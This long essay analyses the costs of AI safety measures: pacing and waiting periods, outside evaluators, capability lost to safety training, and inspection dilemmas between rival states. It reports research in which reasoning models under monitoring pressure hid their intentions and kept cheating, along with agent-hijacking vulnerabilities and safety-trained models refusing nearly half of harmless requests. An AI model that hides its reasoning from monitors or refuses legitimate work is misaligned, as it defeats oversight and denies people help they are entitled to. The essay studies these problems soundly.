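He also explained why he had seen little point in a pause in 2023. Models then were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control, so developers would not have known what to do with the extra time. He wrote that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believed an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to improve alignment.

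Amodei's plan had three steps, which need not happen strictly in order, and it did not include a halt to training. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from governments because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check compliance.

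Anthropic's six-week delay is short compared with the year or two Amodei wants. A single company would need almost nine such delays to gain one year, and its rivals could continue at full speed throughout. This is one reason he wants legislation.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models and could block those that posed unacceptable risks. Embedded evaluators would check the companies' practices. A waiting period would keep a new model from immediately helping to build its successor. The law would also block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

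Critics disagree about whether Amodei's call for a slowdown goes too far. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, who thinks slower development is not enough and wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the startup founder Brivael Le Pogam objects that nobody would control the regulators, and that large companies with many lawyers would shape the rules to keep competitors out. Amodei considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

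### The wait before a model helps build its successor

Anthropic has begun to apply a short version of the waiting period to itself. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety work is exempt, so safety researchers can use the new model two weeks before capability researchers do. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait.

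Amodei proposes that Congress require 60 to 90 days. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes him comparing this to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. According to Freedom Bunker, a qualified agency could extend the period.

The wait usually delays the next model by less than its own length, because researchers can continue with the older model. Suppose the new model would let them work r times as fast. In a wait of W days they do W days' work at the old speed, which the new model would have let them finish in W/r days. The delay is therefore:

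delay = W × (1 − 1/r)

| Speed of research with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
| 1.5 times as fast | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The delay is short while AI adds little to research and approaches the full waiting period once AI does most of the research. This suits Amodei's purpose because he is most worried about AI that can build its successor without human help. The formula assumes that only research speed determines when the next model is ready, so the actual delay is shorter if the developer is waiting for new chips anyway.

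METR's findings about Anthropic give a rough idea of r. According to Tech Trenches, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. Several generations of models contributed to that increase, so one new model probably speeds up research by much less than a factor of two. If so, a 14-day wait may delay the next model by only a few days.

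Frequent releases would make the statutory version much more restrictive. A company that trained four qualifying models a year, each with a 90-day wait, would have to do its capability research with an older model for 360 days of the year. It could respond by training fewer models, each a larger advance. Testers would then have fewer intermediate models to learn from, which could make the next model harder to assess.

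Money cannot shorten a fixed waiting period, but a company can use the time for tests it would have run anyway, in which case the wait may add little delay. A 90-day wait could also give outside evaluators more time than they usually get now.

### How long outside evaluators get

The known periods of access before release range from days to weeks. METR's three weeks with GPT-5 were long by recent standards, but OpenAI gave outside experts about six weeks with its o1 series of models in 2024, from early August to mid-September.

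During those six weeks, the experts received several versions of the model from different stages of training, with different safeguards. An expert who receives the last version a few days before release has only those days to test it.

OpenAI's timetable for Astra left little time for long tests. In August 2026 OpenAI promised that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model's capabilities. On 1 September it announced that the safeguards were sufficient for release. Any test that began after the promise therefore had less than a month to influence that judgement.

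Some testing continues after release, so it doesn't delay the launch. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked, but it attacked the version already on sale. It found two new vulnerabilities that could, in some circumstances, let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using. An attack that combined them with a way to hijack the agent succeeded about half the time. Testing after release saved calendar time, but customers were using a vulnerable product while CAISI tested it.

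Evaluators can stay much longer if they assess a company instead of a single model. METR worked inside Anthropic for about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 during that time, on 22 September. Such an assessment causes little or no delay if the company does not have to wait for its result, but the assessors then have no power to stop a release.

### Can outsiders confirm that a delay happened?

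The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the six-week delay. The company had not published the original November date, and outsiders will not see when pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment work is good enough to proceed. The blog makes the same objection to the 14-day wait, because Anthropic has not said that anyone will record which research jobs use a new model.

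Anthropic's investor prospectus partly answers this objection. In it, filed on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay, the company said it had recently chosen to delay pretraining of a new model for more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. Outsiders cannot check the dates from the filing.

Amodei's answer is embedded evaluators. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his claim that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it describes. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators, but the public sees only what the company allows them to publish, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

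Even with access, evaluators may not check everything. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

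An evaluator with full access could confirm when pretraining began but would find it harder to establish that safety caused the delay. The company might not have been ready in November anyway, perhaps because chips arrived late or an experiment failed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but that at other times circumstances force its choice in ways outsiders cannot easily see.

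A fixed waiting period is easier to verify than a postponed start. An evaluator needs to know when training ended and when capability researchers first used the model, and computer logs can show both. Deciding which work is exempt is harder, since research on making a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful.

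## How much capability does safety give up?

A developer that waits six weeks gets the same model later, but other safety measures leave it with a model that is weaker or will do fewer things. Safety training can lower a model's scores on tasks unrelated to safety and make it refuse legitimate requests. Developers also sometimes withhold an ability or forgo a design that would make a model harder to supervise.

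Benchmarks mostly detect losses of capability that lower a model's scores. A maths test, for example, rarely contains a question that a model would refuse, and no test can score a design that nobody built. Published figures for the capability lost to safety therefore tend to leave out refusals and the designs that developers gave up for safety.

### InstructGPT's lost test scores

OpenAI measured an early loss of capability when it used reinforcement learning to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which gave answers that people preferred. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this training lowered the model's scores on several public tests of answering questions about a passage, choosing a sensible continuation of a text, and translating French into English.

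The team reduced these losses by mixing text from pretraining into the new training. In simplified form, training maximised this quantity:

predicted human preference − β × (drift from the starting model) + γ × (log-likelihood of pretraining text)

β and γ set the weights of the last two terms. With γ at zero, nothing in the formula directly rewarded the model for keeping its general skill with text. Raising γ improved scores on every test, and the model overtook GPT-3 at choosing how a passage continues. It still lagged behind GPT-3 on translation and on two reading comprehension tests. Raising β instead kept the model closer to its starting point, but never fully restored the scores and made the answers less preferred.

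This partial repair used little compute. The final reinforcement learning run for the largest InstructGPT, including the pretraining text, used less than 2 per cent of the compute needed to train GPT-3. However, the experiment provides little evidence of how much capability a model loses when it is trained to refuse harmful requests, because OpenAI prioritised helpfulness in training and let the model carry out such requests.

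### Reasoning models after safety training

Much larger losses appeared in reasoning models, which write out many steps before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three such models, each with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. One set of refusals was short and formulaic, while the other, called SafeChain, included long reasoning about why to refuse.

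The table gives average scores from this experiment and two later ones. The tests differ between experiments, so scores before and after training can be compared only within the same experiment.

| Model | Safety training | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | Short refusals | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| s1.1-32B | Reasoned refusals | 63.4 | 56.3 |
| s1.1-7B | Short refusals | 57.8 | 18.5 |
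| s1.1-7B | Short refusals in the model's own words | 57.8 | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SAVeR² | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | SAVeR² | 73.4 | 73.8 |

In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, training on short refusals cut harmful answers from 60.4 to 0.8 per cent but halved accuracy on maths and science, leaving it below the 40.8 per cent that the model's predecessor had scored before being trained to reason. Training on reasoned refusals lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still answered 30.8 per cent of harmful questions. With LIMO, another of the three models, training on reasoned refusals lowered science accuracy by 8 points and harmful answers rose slightly.

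Training on the short refusals took ten minutes on eight chips, which a developer looking only at compute and calendar time would have considered negligible. The experiment used a simplified process, with safety training at the end and no maths or science mixed in. A commercial developer that mixed in other material, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, would probably lose less capability.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that models lose accuracy in safety training because the training text is unlike their own (*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*). Another model or a person usually writes the refusals, so learning them also teaches the model an unfamiliar way of reasoning. The team had s1.1-7B rewrite the refusals in its own words, then trained it on the rewrites, using the original wherever a rewrite rambled or commented on the task.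 This recovered about three-quarters of the lost accuracy, but the average safety score fell from 99.5 to 96.3.

The explanation fits one of the earlier results. A DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain refusals, and the DeepSeek model in Huang and colleagues' study lost only 1 point of science accuracy when trained on them. But rewriting another set of refusals recovered only 3.4 of the 17.1 points that Xie and colleagues' model had lost.

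Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, changed the training method instead. Each step of training moves the model's parameters in some direction. If s is the direction that improves safety and r the direction that improves reasoning, the two conflict when their product s·r is negative. In that case the method removes the conflicting part of the safety step:

corrected step = s − (s·r / r·r) × r

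The paper proves that the corrected step no longer works against reasoning, but only to first order, meaning for very small steps. Real steps leave a smaller error that can build up over training, so the proof limits the loss but doesn't rule it out. Average scores still barely changed, partly because of the correction and partly because the method also trains on reasoning tasks. Without the correction, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6 instead of 93.1 on a maths test.

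*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defined the safety tax as an inevitable loss of general performance, and concluded that known remedies still left a slight loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), also a survey, found that the loss depends on how researchers train and test a model, and advised against assuming that it is unavoidable. Sun and colleagues' averages support the later view, though mainly for models far smaller than those at the frontier. Their largest model, with 671 billion parameters, fell from 86.6 to 85.3 on a broad knowledge test.

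### A geometric account of the loss

Safety training may harm some abilities more than others because of how a model represents them. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) gives a mathematical theory of this idea. A model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that moving the point in one direction makes the model safer and moving it in another improves a given capability. Training can move the point only a limited distance, B, because developers penalise large departures from the original model.

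Let α be the angle between the safety direction and the capability direction. If capability changes by ΔC, the largest possible gain in safety, ΔS, is:

ΔS = ΔC · cos α + sin α · √(B² − ΔC²)

The next table works this out for B = 1. Its units are distances inside the model, not points on a benchmark.

| Angle α | Change in capability when training aims only at safety | Largest safety gain with capability unchanged |
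|---|---|---|
| 60° | +0.50 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0 | 1.00 |
| 120° | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| 150° | −0.87 | 0.50 |
| 180° | −1.00 | 0 |

When the safety and capability directions are at 90 degrees, they are independent, and training for safety does not lower capability. At 120 degrees, training for safety alone lowers capability by half a unit, but a developer can still get 87 per cent of the safety gain without losing any capability. At 180 degrees, every gain in safety lowers capability by the same amount.

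Young defines the tax rate for a single capability as cos²α, where α is the angle between the safety and capability directions. Squaring removes the sign, so the rate is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees, even though safety training improves the capability at 60 degrees and harms it at 120. Young takes a rate of 1 to mean that any gain in safety requires a loss of capability. By the paper's own definitions, this is true only when the directions are opposite, because the rate is also 1 when they coincide and safety and capability rise together. The rate therefore measures how closely the two are linked, and a developer would need the angle to know whether to expect a loss.

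In the theory, the tax rate also has two parts, one that remains as models grow and one that shrinks. A model has to fit many features into a limited number of dimensions, so unrelated features overlap slightly by accident. If m′ capabilities overlap with safety only by accident and the model has d dimensions, these overlaps add about m′/d to the rate. With 40 such capabilities, widening the model from 4,000 to 8,000 dimensions would reduce the accidental part from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. But if the number of such capabilities grew as fast as the width, the accidental part would not shrink.

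The remaining overlap comes from the tasks themselves, so a larger model would not remove it. Young suggests that persuasive and manipulative writing use the same skills, such as judging what a reader believes, and that knowledge of advanced chemistry also helps someone make dangerous compounds.

Young proves the formula for the trade-off, assuming that safety and capability correspond to straight directions and that training makes only small changes. The result about size also assumes that unrelated features are arranged at random, though Young admits that real models do not learn this way. Young predicts that real models follow these rules, but the paper contains no new experiments. Young does not count agreement with earlier findings as evidence, because many other theories would also agree with them. Researchers could test the prediction by measuring the loss on each task across models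 of different widths to see where it shrinks and where it levels off. The theory covers average behaviour, and Young expects models to give up more capability for safety that must withstand deliberate attack.

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026), a preprint, does find that model width matters. It treats a negative correlation between benchmark scores as an alignment tax, and in five families of models that correlation became positive after the researchers divided the scores by width. This is weak support for Young, because dividing two sets of scores by the same growing number makes both fall together, which can produce a positive correlation by itself.

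*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how many training examples models of different sizes need to reach a set target. Its models have up to 72 billion parameters and use all of them for every token. Most recent leading open models use only a fraction of theirs at a time, so parameter count is no longer a clear measure of size, and tests at the frontier would be harder to interpret.

### When safety work improves performance

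Alignment training made InstructGPT more useful to customers but lowered some of its test scores. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an online essay, argues that this could be common and that researchers should look for techniques that make a model both safer and more capable. Its main example is training on human preferences, which every leading laboratory adopted because it produced better products. The essay quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper that found alignment training improved large models but made those under about 10 billion parameters somewhat less capable.

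Size alone does not prevent a loss of capability, since Huang and colleagues' models had 32 billion parameters and one lost half its accuracy. The kind of training probably matters more. Anthropic trained its model to be helpful as well as harmless, whereas Huang and colleagues trained theirs only on refusals.

Readers of the essay raised the related objection that people comparing two answers reward helpfulness and harmlessness together, so helpfulness could account for the whole improvement. One reader doubted that telling the raters to ignore harmlessness would make the model any less capable. The essay's reply was that preference training changes far more than refusals, which is true but does not show that the harmlessness part helps. As with InstructGPT, the fairer baseline is a model with the same helpfulness training but no safety training.

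Another reader pointed out that a safety technique can raise performance and still be costly if spending the same money elsewhere would have raised it more. A third argued that safety research could make AI more useful on average and still leave safe advanced AI harder to build than dangerous advanced AI.

Both sides in a race would adopt a safety technique that also improved performance, even without an agreement. That would be good for safety but give neither side an advantage. The states would still have to decide whether to accept safety measures that reduce performance.

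### Refusals of legitimate requests

SAVeR² shows that test scores capture refusals poorly. Sun and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The original model refused 4.7 per cent of them on average, and after safety training it refused 47.7 per cent. Further training on harmless prompts lowered this to 22.3 per cent, but the safety score fell from 99.0 to 96.1.

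The version that refused nearly half of these prompts appears to be the same one whose average test score fell by less than a point, because the two have identical safety scores. Anyone who saw only the test scores would have thought that the safety training barely reduced the model's capability. Ordinary users would meet fewer refusals, since the researchers chose prompts that were easy to mistake for harmful ones, but people who work in security, medicine or defence ask such questions regularly.

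Computer security is especially difficult because attackers and defenders both need to find flaws and check whether they are exploitable. ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* quotes Alex Goller of Illumio, a security company, as saying that Hugging Face's staff could not use frontier models while responding to the July break-in. If so, safeguards meant to prevent hacking made it harder for the company to respond.

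### Hacking skills withheld from the public

OpenAI chose to make the public version of Astra refuse advanced hacking requests. In August, the company could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" threshold. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them given only a general goal. OpenAI released Astra in stages in September, starting with vetted members of Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

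OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Daybreak Blue offers general models for defensive work such as analysing malware, while Daybreak Red offers specialised ones, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI designed to refuse fewer high-risk requests. In November the company added a more capable specialised model, which, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, is trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the limits researchers set.

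The ability still exists, so only users without approval lose access to it. A state loses little if its own agencies have access, and it may gain, because the restriction keeps the ability from its rival. However, OpenAI decides who qualifies and for what purpose. Daybreak is for defenders, so OpenAI could refuse a ministry that wanted to use the model for attacks.

Refusal training may also leave the model's knowledge intact. Xie and colleagues needed only ten examples to make a model refuse effectively, and took this as a sign that training activates something the model already knows. *EvalSafetyGap* reports other evidence that training can change refusals more easily than knowledge, but only in some models and settings.

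### Designs forgone to keep reasoning readable

A developer can catch some misbehaviour by reading what a reasoning model writes before it answers. The developer can also train the model against writing plans to cheat on a task, which OpenAI tried in experiments reported in *CoT Monitoring*. Mild pressure of this kind made the models more capable and better aligned. Under strong pressure, they learned to hide their intentions and still cheated at a significant rate.

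The paper therefore suggests that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" by not training strongly on the written reasoning. They would give up some possible improvement in behaviour or performance to keep the reasoning an accurate guide to what the model is doing.

A state would give up more capability if it ruled out a whole type of model. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, discusses models that reason in a "latent space", passing numbers from one step to the next instead of writing words. Such models are harder to monitor even if nobody trains them to hide anything. If they were also more capable, a state that insisted on readable reasoning would fall behind a rival that did not. No before-and-after test can measure this loss, so the state might learn its size only when the rival built the model.

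### How a 1 per cent average can hide a total loss

A single score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which analysts can convert into months of lead, could barely change even when a safety measure removes much of a model's military value. Suppose a model succeeds at all 100 tasks in an equally weighted benchmark, and a safety measure then makes it fail one task completely without affecting the rest. The average falls by 1 per cent, but the model loses all its value to a military that wanted it only for that task, or half if the task provided half its value.

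Sun and colleagues' results contain a milder example. Their 7-billion-parameter model lost 0.7 points on average, but its score on one coding test fell from 39.8 to 33.7. The average covers five tests, so this drop lowered it by only 1.2 points, and slight gains on three other tests offset nearly half of that. Some of the drop may be chance, but a customer who needed the model for programming would want to see the separate scores.

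Safety measures are also unlikely to reduce all capabilities equally. Developers aim them at dangerous abilities, which may be the ones an army or intelligence service wants. In Young's theory, each capability has its own tax rate, and making a model wider can remove the overlap between useful and dangerous skills except in tasks where the two are the same.

Extra compute can make up for a partial loss of capability but not a total one. Suppose a safety measure cuts a model's success rate on a task from 80 to 40 per cent, and the user can recognise a correct answer. If attempts are independent, four of them bring the success rate back above 80 per cent. If the measure instead cuts the rate to 1 per cent, it takes about 160 attempts to get back to 80 per cent. If the model always refuses, no number of attempts will help. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* measures lost performance by the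 compute needed to recover it, so it could not give a finite figure for this loss.

A state in that position would want the safeguard removed, which may help explain the Pentagon's demand for models without usage constraints. A developer can supply a version that refuses less, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. A state that held the model's weights could also try to train the refusals away itself. Restoring the capability would be much harder if the developer had filtered the dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data, because the model would have to learn it from scratch.

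## What does safety reveal to outsiders, and why do states fear it?

A state cannot take back what a test or an inspection has revealed to a rival. It can reverse some other costs of safety, for example by switching off a monitor and using the chips for something else, or by removing a filter that makes a model refuse.

### What safety work reveals, and to whom

The harm from a disclosure depends partly on what the information is about.

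| Content | How safety work can reveal it | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability level | Test results for an unreleased model | Prepare defences, or aim for the same result |
| Training methods | Source code, training data, talks with staff | Copy them |
| Weaknesses | Reports of flaws in a model, its monitors or a data centre | Attack through the flaw, or steal the model |
| Position in the race | Release dates, pauses, numbers of chips | Change its own speed, spending or timing |

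METR (2026) sorts the data it holds into four levels of sensitivity. Outputs from unreleased models are at the third level. The fourth and most sensitive level includes architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. METR therefore guards a company's methods and plans more closely than its test results. A government might rank them differently, since proof that an unreleased model can break into power stations could matter more to it than the model's release date.

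The harm also depends on who receives the information. A test result does a state little harm if only its own government sees it. A contracted evaluator promises to keep results secret, so a rival gets them only through a leak or theft. Anything the developer publishes reaches the rival. Companies may worry more than states do about telling their own government, because it can regulate them or favour a competitor.

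Even a bare fact about the race can be valuable. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, model two firms working on a project whose first stage may be impossible. As long as each firm would announce a success at once, silence makes both more pessimistic. After time t without news, the probability they give to the first stage being possible is:

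α · e^(−2Ht) / (α · e^(−2Ht) + 1 − α)

Here α is the firms' initial estimate of the probability that the stage is possible, and H is the rate at which each firm would succeed if it were. Suppose α is 50 per cent and H is 0.1 a month. After a year of silence, the firms' estimate has fallen to 8 per cent and they may be about to give up. Learning that the other firm had succeeded would raise a firm's estimate to 100 per cent, even if it heard nothing about how.

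In the model, firms announce an early success to claim the reward, but hide a later one, hoping the rival will quit. States have no patent office to reward an early announcement, so they probably have less reason to announce. Knowing a rival's progress can also change how much risk a state will take.

### How disclosure differs from the other costs

A state can neither recover lost weeks nor take back what a rival has learned, but the delay stops growing once work restarts. The rival can keep using the information and pass it on to others. Some information loses its value over time. A release date is useless after the release, and a training method becomes less valuable when someone finds a better one. But knowledge of a weak point in a data centre may stay useful for as long as the building stands.

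The same leak could erase a large part of a developer's lead over one rival and none of its lead over another. The loss depends on what the rival already knew and whether it can use the rest. A training method that needs 100,000 advanced chips, for example, is of little use to a state with 10,000. This makes the loss from a disclosure harder to estimate than the overhead of a monitor, which a developer can calculate from its own records.

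The discloser may also never find out that a document has been copied, because copying leaves no usage charges to investigate. Even a theft that does leave charges can go unnoticed at first. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to publicly available models from a METR researcher's poorly protected server and used credits worth about $600,000 over three weeks. METR, which often runs very large tests, did not notice at first, but eventually realised that none of its evaluations explained the extra use.

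### Why an inspection can endanger the inspected state

Coe and Vaynman explain why two states may fail to agree on arms limits that would leave both better off. In their model, state B may arm and state A may monitor it. B can pay a cost k in each period to try to arm, and the attempt succeeds with probability λ. B will keep a promise not to arm if:

δ · [λ + τ · (1 − λ)] · S ≥ δ · λ · G − k

The left side is what B risks by cheating. S is the value the deal creates by avoiding arms spending and conflict. A can pass this value on to B as a reward for complying. B loses the reward if it succeeds in arming, because A then finds out. B also loses it if monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded, which happens with probability τ. The right side is what B hopes to gain. G is the advantage of being armed over being caught and punished, and δ makes future gains worth slightly less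 than present ones.

Monitoring must therefore be good enough to make cheating unattractive, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. Their security requirement sets an upper limit on monitoring. If A learns too much from monitoring about how to fight B, A will do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. B can foresee this and will refuse that much monitoring. A deal is possible only if the least monitoring that satisfies A is no more than the most that is safe for B.

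Suppose A needs a 70 per cent chance of detecting a violation. Satellites alone give it a 40 per cent chance, and inspections of a few declared sites raise that to 75. If B can safely allow monitoring that gives A up to an 80 per cent chance, the two can agree on those inspections. If the sites also hold other military secrets, B's limit might be only 60 per cent, and no inspection regime would work for both.

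In the model, a deal would always be possible without the security problem, even if B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, A would see a violation at once and be no worse off than without a deal. So distrust alone does not explain arms races, because inspections could overcome it if they revealed only whether a state was complying. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both states can arm, as the United States and China can.

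The trade-off is worse when the banned activity is small, quick, easy to mistake for civilian work or close to other secrets. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit without inspections than equally powerful cyber weapons. AI training looks more like the cyber weapons. Developers can train a dangerous model and a harmless one on the same chips in the same building, which may also serve the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe add in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that states do not want a limit on military technology to deprive them of valuable civilian uses. However, a large data centre is hard to hide from satellites, so a limit on the number of such centres would be easier to check from outside than a ban on a kind of training.

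One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors looking for banned weapons needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, where he lived, and to the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had already placed people in inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspections of these sites even though it had suspended its programmes by 1996, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

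A state may also fear revealing its weakness to a friend. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have shown the French how little Britain could do to defend France. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count without entering the shipyards.

The three settings that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, so the trade-off matters. But we cannot tell from three settings how often it was decisive, and other scholars give more weight to domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks are hard to satisfy because each side refuses the intrusive inspections that would satisfy them.

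### Inspections in the test ban talks

The negotiations over a nuclear test ban between 1958 and 1963 ran into the same problem. Instruments outside a country could usually detect nuclear explosions in the air or under water. Underground tests were harder to identify, because seismographs could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The United States and Britain therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors.

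Soviet leaders called this espionage. For several years, secrecy hid the fact that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, implied. An inspection team travelling through the country to investigate an earthquake might also have learned military secrets like this one.

The United States first asked for 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory and had lowered its demand to seven by early 1963. Khrushchev offered two or three. The two sides never agreed on a number, and in August 1963 they signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests to continue and provided for no inspections, since each side could watch for violations with its own instruments.

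This outcome fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, though they do not discuss these talks in their article. But fear of disclosure probably explains the Soviet Union's general resistance to inspections better than it explains the last stage of the bargaining, when the talks failed over the difference between three inspections and seven. A state that can tolerate three inspections can probably tolerate seven if it controls where the inspectors go and what they carry. President Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and many senators thought even seven inspections were too few. Weapons designers in both countries wanted to keep testing.

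### Where rivals could cooperate on AI safety

Cooperation between the United States and China on AI safety could reveal secrets even without an inspection. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) assesses four areas of research against four risks. Joint research might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than one's own country, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

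| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Advantage to the rival | Exposure of other secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification, or checking claims about AI systems | Unlikely for most methods | Avoidable if checks cover only facts both sides know | Possible, for example about chips or data centre security | A hidden backdoor could fake compliance |
| Protocols, such as shared safety standards | Little risk | Minimal | Avoidable by leaving out sensitive topics | No direct harm, but a state could steer standards its own way |
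| Infrastructure, such as shared computers and software | Possible, though perhaps small | Less likely, because both sides can use it | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of computers, or backdoors |
| Evaluations of what models can do | Unlikely directly | Test methods can also improve a model | High for hacking, low for bias | Joint tests may open up models and systems |

They conclude that verification and protocols are easier areas for rivals than infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not advise against the last two. Evaluations are harder, even though a test only measures a model, because good testers know how to get the best performance out of a model, and their techniques also work outside the test. For example, asking models to think step by step improved their results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products.

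These are expert judgements; Bucknall and colleagues did not measure how much information past joint projects had leaked. They also rate research on verification rather than verification itself, and helping to design a check exposes much less than undergoing one. Inspectors who come to count the chips in a data centre may also see its security systems, so a state could accept the joint research and still refuse the inspection.

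### What embedded evaluators see

Coe and Vaynman suggest that states might avoid the trade-off they describe by letting a third party inspect everything and report only whether the inspected state had complied. Both states would have to trust the third party to report cheating and to keep out spies. Embedded evaluators are the closest existing equivalent, although they report to the company and the public, not to a rival state.

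According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the METR team at Anthropic has company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR researchers as they would to colleagues working on alignment. It cannot block what METR publishes, but it can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR may then tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the request was justified.

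Other outsiders at Anthropic see less. SecureBio, a biosafety organisation, is in the lowest of three tiers. It does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

OpenAI began with stricter terms. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to its pilot review in July and August 2026. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices the company lent them never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

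In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms. Depending on the evaluation, the evaluators may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and model versions saved at different points in training. Six people from Apollo will work at the company for four months. They can publish what an employee told them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The blogger welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

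Redactions protect secrets but make a report's claims harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version of Anthropic's risk report with five passages that the public version leaves out, so readers have to trust METR about what those passages support. An American customer may accept that, but the Chinese government would have less reason to, because METR works with the companies it assesses and the US government could put pressure on both.

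### How the information could leak

An evaluator that works for several companies holds secrets from each of them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access between March and June 2026 to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information such as how the companies used them. A foreign intelligence service could learn about four leading developers by breaking into one small organisation.

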